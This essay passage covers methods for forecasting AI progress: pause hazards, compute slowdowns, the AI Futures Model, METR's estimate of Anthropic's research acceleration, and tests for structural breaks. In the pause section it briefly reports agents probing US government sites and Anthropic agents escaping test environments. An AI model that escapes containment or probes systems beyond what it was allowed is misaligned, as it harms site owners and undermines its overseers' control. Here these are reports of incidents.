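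The risk of a pause lowers the chance of reaching the milestone within the year by only about 4 percentage points, although a hazard of 0.2 means an 18% chance of a pause in that time. Multiplying the original 50% chance of reaching the milestone by the 82% chance of no pause gives 41%, which is too low because it excludes cases in which the milestone arrives first, such as when it arrives in March and the pause would have come in October.

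So far the pause lasts forever. To let it end, add a rate ρ at which work resumes, and track the probability that work is active or paused:

yearly change in active = −(λ + θ) × active + ρ × paused

yearly change in paused = θ × active − ρ × paused

The remaining probability is for futures that have reached the milestone. With ρ = 2, pauses last six months on average. In the last row of the table, the pause is permanent, but its hazard rises with capability, from 0.2 at the start to 0.6 after one year and 1.0 after two.

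| Chance of reaching the milestone within | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Pauses of six months on average | 48% | 72% | 96% |
| Permanent pause, constant hazard | 46% | 65% | 77% |
| Permanent pause, rising hazard | 44% | 56% | 59% |

These assumptions barely affect a one-year forecast, but over five years the length of the pause matters a lot. Permanent pauses lower the chance by 20 percentage points, and six-month pauses lower it by about one.

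The last row is too pessimistic if capability also raises the hazard of the milestone, which it presumably does. If both hazards double, λ/(λ + θ) stays the same, and the first of the two events is likely to come sooner. Forecasters should therefore ask whether the risk of a pause is growing faster than the chance of the milestone.

Accidents can also abruptly raise the hazard of a pause. Suppose a serious incident happens every two years on average, and the pause hazard is 1.25 a year for three months after one and 0.05 at other times. The long-run average is still about 0.2, so a forecast made long before any incident hardly changes. But right after an incident, the chance of a pause within three months is 27%, compared with 5% if the hazard were constant. In a quarter unaffected by an incident, it is about 1%. This is a small regime-switching model with observable incidents in place of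 the hidden growth rate. It also fits OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, which both followed incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

One company's pause doesn't stop the others. If three equally capable companies each contribute a third of λ, and only one is at risk of a permanent pause, the one-year chance of the milestone is 49%. But companies may not pause independently. After its own agents escaped from test environments, Anthropic also suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

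### Where the rates could come from

The obvious way to estimate how often pauses happen is to count past ones. OpenAI had two in the first eleven months of 2026, which suggests a rate of about 2.2 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.9. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and assuming there were no pauses before 2026, lowers the estimate to 0.5. Neither figure helps much in estimating the rate of long, industry-wide pauses, which have never happened. Four years without one are consistent with any rate up to about 0.75 a year, including both the 0.2 used above and a rate as low as 0.01.

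Incidents are more common than pauses, and a forecaster could estimate how often they happen and how often one leads to a pause. The difficulty is that

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

The number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look for them and when companies disclose them. Anthropic found three escapes only when it reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity test runs, and the two affected companies had noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing such cases, and later that month it disclosed summer incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. A chart by publication date would show a surge in September even if agents had become no more dangerous. Sorting by incident date helps, but it makes the latest months look too safe because some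 of their incidents haven't been disclosed yet. Counts from public collections such as the AI Incident Database can also rise after a famous case, because these collections rely heavily on press reports and journalists then look harder for incidents.

Prediction markets could supply a hazard rate directly, but they are least reliable for rare events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that at a price of 5 cents, other traders must spend 19 dollars to offset each dollar a manipulator spends. Those traders would earn about 5% if they were right, no more than a year's interest in 2023. In the paper's table of nuclear forecasts from late 2022, Polymarket put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon within two months at 6%, while Good Judgment, a forecasting company, gave 5% for a detonation in Ukraine within twelve months. As constant hazards, these are 0.37 and 0.05 a year, a sevenfold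 difference. Some of the gap may be legitimate, since the questions differ slightly and the danger may have been concentrated in the first few weeks.

People also compare AI with nuclear power after Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Orders for new American reactors had collapsed years before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. They ordered no new reactors for decades after the accident, but a forecaster who placed the breakpoint in 1979 would blame the accident for a decline that had already begun.

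The answer also depends on the measure. France kept building reactors between 1979 and 1990, and nuclear output in the United States more than doubled over the same period because utilities finished many of the plants they were already building. Similarly, a ban on new AI training runs could have no effect on the ECI for months, while companies release models they have already trained. The comparison is weakest on timing. A reactor took around a decade to build and needed a licence, whereas a training run takes weeks or months and still needs no permission in the United States.

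### A gradual brake

Development could also slow without any accident or decision to pause, if companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the present rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this for METR's time horizon. In their model the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and companies improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If the horizon and compute have both grown exponentially, it follows that

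future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

where growth is measured on a logarithmic scale. If compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI with a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the same milestone slips by seven years, because it comes later and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. A slope change differs from a pause mainly in that it delays distant milestones more than near ones. A six-month pause delays every later milestone by at most six months.

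Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, the lower estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and doubles every 131 days. If the doubling time immediately rose to 262 days, a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) would arrive 1.2 years later than on the old trend, and a one-year horizon 2.5 years later.

The published dates are already outdated because they assume a doubling time of seven months, and progress has been faster. Starting from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, a doubling time of 131 days gives a one-month horizon by the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. On that trend, the slowdown would delay only later milestones.

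The link between compute and the horizon is also uncertain. To test it, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms are the same and only the compute varies. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within the families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the compute was used. There were some signs of diminishing returns at the top of the range, and allowing for them increases the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty rises unevenly with task length, so equal gains in compute may not multiply the horizon by equal amounts.

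Recent history suggests a weaker link between compute and the time horizon. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, even though the world's quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown more slowly. This isn't a direct test, because the model concerns one company's research compute rather than the world's capacity. Companies may also have found ways to get more from each chip, such as reasoning training. The model also assumes that compute, rather than researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If human researchers are included, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. AI that does the research itself could change the result much more, but Whitfill and colleagues exclude the case in which it speeds up progress without extra compute.

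## The AI Futures Model: when a change of pace comes from inside the model

The AI Futures Model includes the case that Whitfill and colleagues left out, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, built it to estimate when AI will take over AI research and how fast AI will progress after that. Growth in the model can stay almost steady for a long time and then accelerate sharply without any outside event, whereas in a jump process or a regime-switching model a sudden change arrives at a random date. In November 2026 the group concluded that such an acceleration was already under way, and that it was larger than in nearly all of its simulations.

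### Effective compute and the milestones

The model's central quantity is

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency is the capability developers get from each unit of computing power. A method that reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute triples effective compute. In the model, the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set the model's ECI at 161 points, rising by 15 a year.

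Companies raise software efficiency through research, which takes labour and experiments. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the coding and gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Research then speeds up, which makes software efficiency, and therefore effective compute, grow faster.

The forecasts cover three milestones on this path. An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

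The simplest way to date the automated coder uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a member of the group, put uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20. That gives

5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

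or May 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of at most 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's own staff survey averaged 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The full model combines this method with two others, based on time horizons and on company revenue.

### An acceleration without a shock

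Ryan Greenblatt gives a simplified formula for the feedback in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is the factor by which AI speeds up the company's staff, and C is experiment compute relative to its trend. The 1/3 is the share of progress that comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. If C = 1 and staff work four times as fast, progress is about 1.75 times as fast as before.

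To add a feedback loop, we can assume that the ECI would grow by 15 points a year without AI's help, that AI initially makes staff 10% faster, and that this gain doubles with every 6 ECI points, which is close to what Kokotajlo's five-month figure implies.

| Months elapsed | ECI points gained | Staff speed | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.4 | 1.14 |
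| 13 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 17 | 24 | 2.6 | 1.46 |
| 20 | 30 | 4.2 | 1.80 |
| 22 | 36 | 7.4 | 2.34 |
| 24 | 42 | 13.8 | 3.16 |

In the first 13 months the pace rises by a fifth, which would be hard to see in noisy data. In the next 11 months it rises by a factor of two and a half. The model applies the same rule throughout, so it has no breakpoint, although a bent line fitted to its output would show one.

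A regime-switching model would describe the first 20 months about equally well, but its forecasts would then differ. At a pace of 1.8, a forecaster who thinks growth has switched to a new constant rate expects another 13.5 points in six months, while the feedback example gives about 21. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter of a regime-switching model couldn't say when the next switch would come, whereas the parameters of the feedback model determine when growth speeds up. If the gain in staff speed doubled every 9 points instead of every 6, the progress in the table would take 35 months. Adding a random switch to faster growth to a feedback model would count the acceleration twice if both represented the same cause.

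The example leaves out diminishing returns. Once AI does most of the work, research effort doubles about every 11 points (6 / 0.55). If improvements become twice as hard to find every 15 points, effort grows faster than difficulty and progress keeps accelerating, but if they become twice as hard every 8 points, the acceleration fades. This is partly why people mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026) observed in July that some use the term for any feedback from AI to better AI, and others only for feedback above a certain strength.

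### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was 2030. The group's model at the time gave December 2028, and Lifland's date was later because he had added time for unknown errors in the model.

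During 2025 the authors' dates moved later, towards those of a more conservative team at the forecasting company FutureSearch. They came back early in 2026. These are the medians for an automated coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| After the new model of December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

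Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. After METR released its new task suite and recent models stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 so impressed him. This was a judgement about the capability required, which could not have come from extrapolating a trend.

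The dates moved less in the August update, and the group felt somewhat more confident because all three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same answer. But one person had chosen the inputs to all three methods, and all three fed into the same model of how AI speeds up research. The update was also the first to state the no-slowdown condition clearly. Some of the authors had already been assuming it, while the documentation had implied the opposite, so differences between earlier forecasts and those from August on may partly reflect a change in the question.

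On 10 November the group announced a much bigger change. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. According to Lifland and colleagues, all the authors now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

### Grading one scenario

Before that, the group had used its own AI 2027 scenario as a forecasting tool. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction with what happened and expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule. The overall pace was about 65% in February 2026. By July, with more data, it was about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%.

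Progress varied widely across the predictions behind the average. In the story, AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons were at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on whether you grade the graph published with the story, which contained an error, or the model behind it. The average also depends on the method. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

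At a given pace, an event that the story places T months after April 2025 should arrive T / pace months after that date. The story's takeoff begins after 21 months and ends after 33, so at 65% it would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusting for this moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75%, without the adjustment, it would begin in August 2027.

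Dividing by a constant pace treats the story as a trend line, which fits badly with a story about feedback. The clearest example is the amount by which AI speeds up research. In February this speed-up was well behind the story's schedule, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up. In November Lifland and colleagues judged from METR's new estimate that it was five months ahead. The overall grade had not indicated that this change was coming. The grade also depends on which quantities it includes. Naam finds that the story's 80% time horizons are more than 110 times those measured inside OpenAI and Google.

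Grading a scenario tests its speed and details, but not whether the forecaster's probabilities were good. If one forecaster gave events this fast a 90% chance, another gave them 10%, and both published the same story, both would get the same 65%. The details of any long story are also individually improbable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving only about 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs adopt in the story.

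Setting a story in the most likely year also makes it look more probable than its authors think it is. Suppose the wait for a milestone, counted from April 2025, follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a median of four years and a standard deviation of 0.7 in the logarithm. The distribution then peaks in September 2027, but the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of that year is only 30%. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gave an even wider range for superintelligence, from June 2027 to beyond 2100, with a median of April 2028, while the story has it in December 2027. A forecast can be scored for calibration only if it gives a distribution like this one.

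### The estimate that surprised the model

The evidence behind the November revision came from METR's report on Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, they found that capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A true figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised METR.

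Judging by the public releases alone, Anthropic's scores up to July looked more like a single step at Claude Mythos Preview that later faded than a lasting change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the step was a defensible reading of the public models but no longer works once METR's chart adds the unreleased ones. Forecasters outside the company had no access to the unreleased models' scores, which settle the question.

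METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group.

Greenblatt's formula shows why it seemed so improbable. One estimate the group relied on in August was that AI made research staff 1.7 times as fast, which implies a pace of about 1.2. If the gain doubled every five months, the pace would have reached about 1.3 by November. For a pace of 1.7, staff would have to work 3.7 times as fast, so the gain would have had to double about every six weeks. It is more likely that the August starting point was already too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated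 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports this, finding it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Filtering simulated histories

The group updated the model by filtering its simulations. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain parameter and runs the history that follows. After many runs, the forecaster keeps only the histories that match what has since happened and takes the new forecast from those. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, because parameter values that often produce the observed result are kept more often. Keeping the histories in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 gave a median SAR date of February 2027, only three months later.

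Lifland and colleagues then also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. This moved the dates later, because histories that reached 1.7 in November had typically been rising faster than a May value of 1.2 implies. One extra reading therefore matters a great deal when the forecast depends on how fast the speed-up is growing, even though this reading was itself a guess.

The group set these results beside several simpler methods:

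| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Simulations filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's chart of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

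The filtered date is the earliest, partly because the model, unlike most of the simple extrapolations, lets automation speed up progress further in the meantime. It is also the most fragile. If the group ran 10,000 histories with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7. The forecast would then come entirely from a small part of the distribution that had hardly mattered before, and nobody had much reason to check its shape.

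Filtering on 1.7 also treats that number as known, but METR's range for total progress is 1.3 to 3, which becomes about 1.2 to 2.6 if 80% of the excess over 1 is due to AI. A gentler method weights each history by how well it fits uncertain evidence. Suppose the model had put 60% of its probability near 1.3 and 3% near 1.7, and METR's findings are six times as likely if the true value is 1.7 as if it is 1.3. The odds would still be 60 to 18 in favour of 1.3, so someone who trusted the old model would have concluded that METR's estimate was probably too high. Accepting 1.7 means deciding that the model was wrong, which makes it questionable to use the same model to forecast the next year.

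Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in both the model's parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. They did find that each ECI point must recently have added more to the speed of research than it used to. Research taste may be part of the reason. In the typical surviving history, AI already matched the median researcher's taste by September. Brendan Halstead had noted in August that the group wasn't tracking taste as an indicator, even though early results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

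### Doubts about METR's estimate

Anthropic made redactions to protect information that might help competitors, and these cover the evidence for METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

The published part is weaker. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

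*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the 80%, although Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but didn't rule out experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the trend implied, Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of 1.24 without any help from AI. Some of this has probably happened, because a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong reason to give them more experiments to run. To explain a total pace of 1.9, staff would have to be 4.7 times as fast with experiment compute on trend, but only 2.7 times as fast with twice as much.

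The second dispute is about how much faster people really work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress takes a labour speed-up of perhaps 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. Her estimate is higher than Greenblatt's 5.3 because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Tadepalli finds such figures not credible. If staff were 7 times as fast, the formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their median answer was 30%, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3.

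This comparison is biased against Anthropic's number, though, because OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest AI and GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. Their answers measure only the latest part of the gain. The researchers also work at a different company. The survey is a good reason to doubt 12, but it doesn't show that the true figure is near 1.3.

Even if METR is right about research, superintelligence need not follow quickly. Tadepalli points out that getting from a SAR to an AI that beats experts at everything may require data from outside AI research, and METR's report has no evidence on this. Davidson separates the feedback loop into stages and finds the report more informative about some than others. It is strong evidence that rising capability adds a lot of research labour. It also counts against the view that a shortage of experiments would already have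 held back a doubling of the pace, but a shortage could still appear later. Davidson therefore still considers compute bottlenecks plausible, and they would weaken the feedback just when it becomes strongest in the AI Futures Model.

### What revisions reveal about a forecaster

Forecasters who move their dates this much invite the charge that their probabilities mean little. The rule that the direction of revisions should be unpredictable has an exact form, which allows a test. A coherent forecaster's probability for an event equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

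P(event) = Σ P(news) × P(event | news)

Revisions can still be lopsided. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 at 20%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that a report will raise this to 65%. Without the report, the probability must fall to 15%, since 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 15% = 20%. Most forecasters in this position would drift slowly towards later dates, and a few would suddenly jump towards earlier ones. The group's record of a drift in 2025 and a jump in November 2026 looks rather like this pattern.

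The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, and it can fail for median dates. With a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the median wait is always 3.5 years. Each year that passes without the event therefore moves the median date back by a year, and even a coherent forecaster knows this in advance. A fair test of a group's revisions compares its successive probabilities for an event such as "a SAR before 2028", with the definition and the conditions unchanged.

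The directions of a few revisions prove very little. From April 2025 to November 2026 the group's dates moved later once and earlier three times, but four tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven 10 times out of 16. A more common complaint is that forecasters respond too slowly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and argues that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. If the group had given that figure much weight, part of the November revision should have come in September. Tadepalli suspects the opposite error and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric".

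The size of a revision says more, and there is a simple limit on it. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p, then

chance of ever reaching probability q ≤ p / q

because the event goes on to happen in a fraction q of the cases that reach q, and it can't happen more often than p overall. Suppose that Lifland gave a SAR by the end of 2027 a 15% chance in August and 60% in November. A coherent forecaster makes a move like that up to a quarter of the time. It is no proof of a missing tail, and the August distributions for dates did in fact have early tails. Lifland and colleagues had then given a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 in two of the three authors' forecasts, and by June 2027 in Lifland's.

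The forecast for the speed-up itself looks worse. A forecaster who gives a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance should later raise that to, say, 60% at most 7% of the time. If a better model would have given such a speed-up a 20% chance, METR's result, taken at face value, favours that model over the old one by 5 to 1. A forecaster who was 75% confident that the old tails were right should now be about 38% confident. The three authors' forecasts count as only one observation in this update, because they shared a model and the same mistake could have misled them all.

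## The three methods compared on the same numbers

Two forecasters can agree on an index's average path and still disagree badly about how far it might stray. Suppose three of them expect an index to gain 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the ECI. All three allow for ordinary noise that accumulates with a variance of 9 a year, so its standard deviation is 3 points after one year. They differ only in how they represent shocks:

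- Jumps: the index drifts up by 11 points a year. Jumps arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year, and their sizes follow a bell curve with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 3.
- Regimes: there is a 70% chance that growth is 18 points a year and a 30% chance that it is 8. Whichever rate applies stays fixed.
- Scenarios: a decision in the first year leads to a gain of 17.5 points with a probability of 80%, or 5 points with a probability of 20%. After that, growth is 15 points a year in both cases.

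The mean gain is 15 points after one year and 30 after two in every case, since 11 + 0.5 × 8, 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 8 and 0.8 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 5 all equal 15. The standard deviations are very different:

| Method | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend with noise only | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Jumps | 6.7 | 9.5 | 15.1 |
| Regimes | 5.5 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| Scenarios | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.4 |

### How the uncertainty grows

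After t years (and at least one, for the scenarios), the variances are

jumps: 9t + 0.5 × (8² + 3²) × t = 9t + 36.5t

regimes: 9t + 0.7 × 0.3 × (18 − 8)² × t² = 9t + 21t²

scenarios: 9t + 0.8 × 0.2 × (17.5 − 5)² = 9t + 25

Jumps in one year are independent of jumps in the next, so each year adds the same amount of variance, and years with many jumps are often offset by years with few. With regimes, the same error repeats every year. If growth is really 8 points a year, a forecast of 15 is 7 points too high after one year, 14 after two and 35 after five. This error grows in proportion to t, so its variance grows with t². In the scenarios, the decision moves the index only once, so the gap between the two outcomes stays at 12.5 points.

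The jump forecast is the most uncertain for about the first 21 months, and the regime forecast is after that, so which kind of shock matters most depends on the forecast horizon.

Treating regimes as fixed overstates the uncertainty over very long periods, because growth rates can change again. If growth leaves the fast rate at a hazard of 0.15 a year and the slow rate at a hazard of 0.35, the long-run split stays at 70 to 30, but the variance from regimes is 62 instead of 84 after two years and about 670 instead of 2,100 after ten. Over periods long enough to include many switches, the variance grows roughly in proportion to t, as it does with jumps.

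The forecasts also differ in how they change after the first year's result. If the index gains 27 points in the first year, the jump and scenario forecasts for the second year are both a further 15 points. The regime forecast rises to 18, because a gain of 27 almost rules out the slow rate. If the index gains only 5 points in the first year, the jump and scenario forecasts are still 15, but the regime forecast falls to 8.

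### Same spread, opposite tails

After two years the jump and regime forecasts have nearly the same standard deviation, but they warn of opposite dangers.

| Gain over two years | Noise only | Jumps | Regimes | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 points | 0.02% | 1.9% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| 25 to 35 points | 76% | 39% | 29% | 57% |
| Over 45 points | 0.02% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The jump forecast has a long upper tail because two or three jumps can occur close together. The regime forecast has two peaks, at 16 and 36 points, and a gain of 36 is almost three times as likely as the mean gain of 30. The scenario forecast has a single peak at about 32.5 points and a shoulder around 20, with little probability below 15.

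The directions of these tails depend on the numbers chosen. With a 30% chance of 22 points a year and a 70% chance of 12, the regime forecast would have the same mean and variance, but its long tail would be at the top. A forecaster who matches only the mean and standard deviation to past data may therefore put the long tail on the wrong side.

### What a few dozen releases can identify

Suppose someone wants to estimate all these numbers from four years of data with 40 model releases. The average growth rate is the easiest to estimate, but the accumulating noise alone gives it a standard error of 1.5 points a year. Doubling the number of releases over the same four years would reduce measurement error but not this error, because the same accumulated noise would affect the extra models.

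Jumps are much harder to estimate. A rate of 0.5 a year means about two jumps in four years. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives 95% limits of 0.24 and 7.22 for the expected number when the count is two, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.8 a year. Across that range, with the mean gain held at 15, the standard deviation of the one-year forecast runs from 3.7 to 11.9. If the sizes of the two jumps have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.3 to 96 points, so the data contain almost no information about it.

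With fixed regimes, if growth has always been 18 points a year, the data can establish that rate fairly quickly, but they provide no evidence of the rate of 8 or its 30% weight. Similarly, a forecaster can't use past releases, however many, to estimate how likely a government is to approve a chip next spring. These numbers have to come from other technologies, expert judgement or knowledge of the decision itself.

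### When a real break is better ignored

The jump forecast has five parameters, compared with two for a plain trend with noise. Each extra parameter has to be estimated, and the estimation error can reduce forecast accuracy more than the parameter improves it. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) works out when this happens for a single break.

Take 16 quarterly gains, 12 from before a change in the growth rate and 4 from after it. Averaging only the last four gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of current growth. Averaging all 16 gives a steadier estimate, but three quarters of the data come from the old rate. When the date of the break is known, using all the data is more accurate if

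change in growth < σ / √(T × τ × (1 − τ))

where σ is the noise in each reading, T the number of readings and τ the share from before the break. The right-hand side is also the standard error of the estimated change. With a noise variance of 9 a year, σ is 1.5 points a quarter, so the threshold is 0.87 points a quarter, or about 3.5 points a year. A smaller change is real but not worth modelling yet.

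Forecasters usually have to estimate the date of the break too, which raises the threshold. Pick's summary, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), puts it at about three standard deviations for a break early in the data. It is lower for later breaks, but never below one standard deviation. In this example, the threshold is between 3.5 and 10 points a year. The ECI's acceleration in 2024, about 7 points a year, would fall within that range, so a forecaster with only a year of data after the break could reasonably have hesitated.

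Boot and Pick then examined 130 American economic series. Breaks large enough to matter for forecasting were two to three times less common than the standard Andrews test indicates, and modelling only those breaks gave substantially smaller errors. With four readings, the thresholds are only a guide, because the theory behind them covers large samples. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* points out that there are usually few data points after a break, even when the whole series is long.

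### Simple rules that adapt quickly

A forecaster who can't predict or estimate a break can still recover from it quickly. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) argues that most serious forecast failures come from unexpected changes in a series' average. For an index of AI capability, a change in average growth is a change in slope. After such a change, a model that keeps pulling its forecasts back to the old average repeats the same error. Leaving out a relevant cause usually does less damage, because it makes the forecasts less precise but not consistently too high or too low.

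A forecaster can use intercept correction, which adds the most recent forecast error to the next forecast, instead of building a better model of the break. An even simpler rule is to assume that growth next year will equal growth last year.

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) tests such rules on British economic growth from 2008 to 2011, which included a deep recession. A model that predicted annual growth from its own past had a typical error of 1.65 percentage points. Intercept correction cut this to 0.98 and removed most of the bias. Unemployment from 2009 to 2014 had no such shift, and there the correction made forecasts worse, raising one model's typical error from 0.90 points to 1.10. Castle and colleagues compare these rules to insurance, because they reduce errors after a shift but increase them in quiet times.

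If growth in the example index is steady, a forecast from last year alone has a typical error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.4 for a forecast from the average of the last four years. If growth instead rose one year ago from 8 points per year to 15, the four-year average is 9.75, and its typical error for next year is 6.2 points. The typical error of the last-year forecast is still 4.2.

After a one-off 8-point jump, though, the last-year rule overshoots the following year's gain by 8 points, while the four-year average overshoots by 2. A forecaster should start from the new level and keep the old growth rate if the jump is a level shift, but move back towards the old line if it is a measurement error. Castle and colleagues note that these corrections go in opposite directions, so guessing wrong makes the error larger. For the newest AI model, a partial correction is safer until a second result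 arrives.

More elaborate models don't reliably beat such rules. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared models of breaks on 60 economic series and found that none was consistently best. Modelling the breaks formally often helped, but a simple forecast from a moving window of recent data also did well in many cases.

### Scoring a whole distribution

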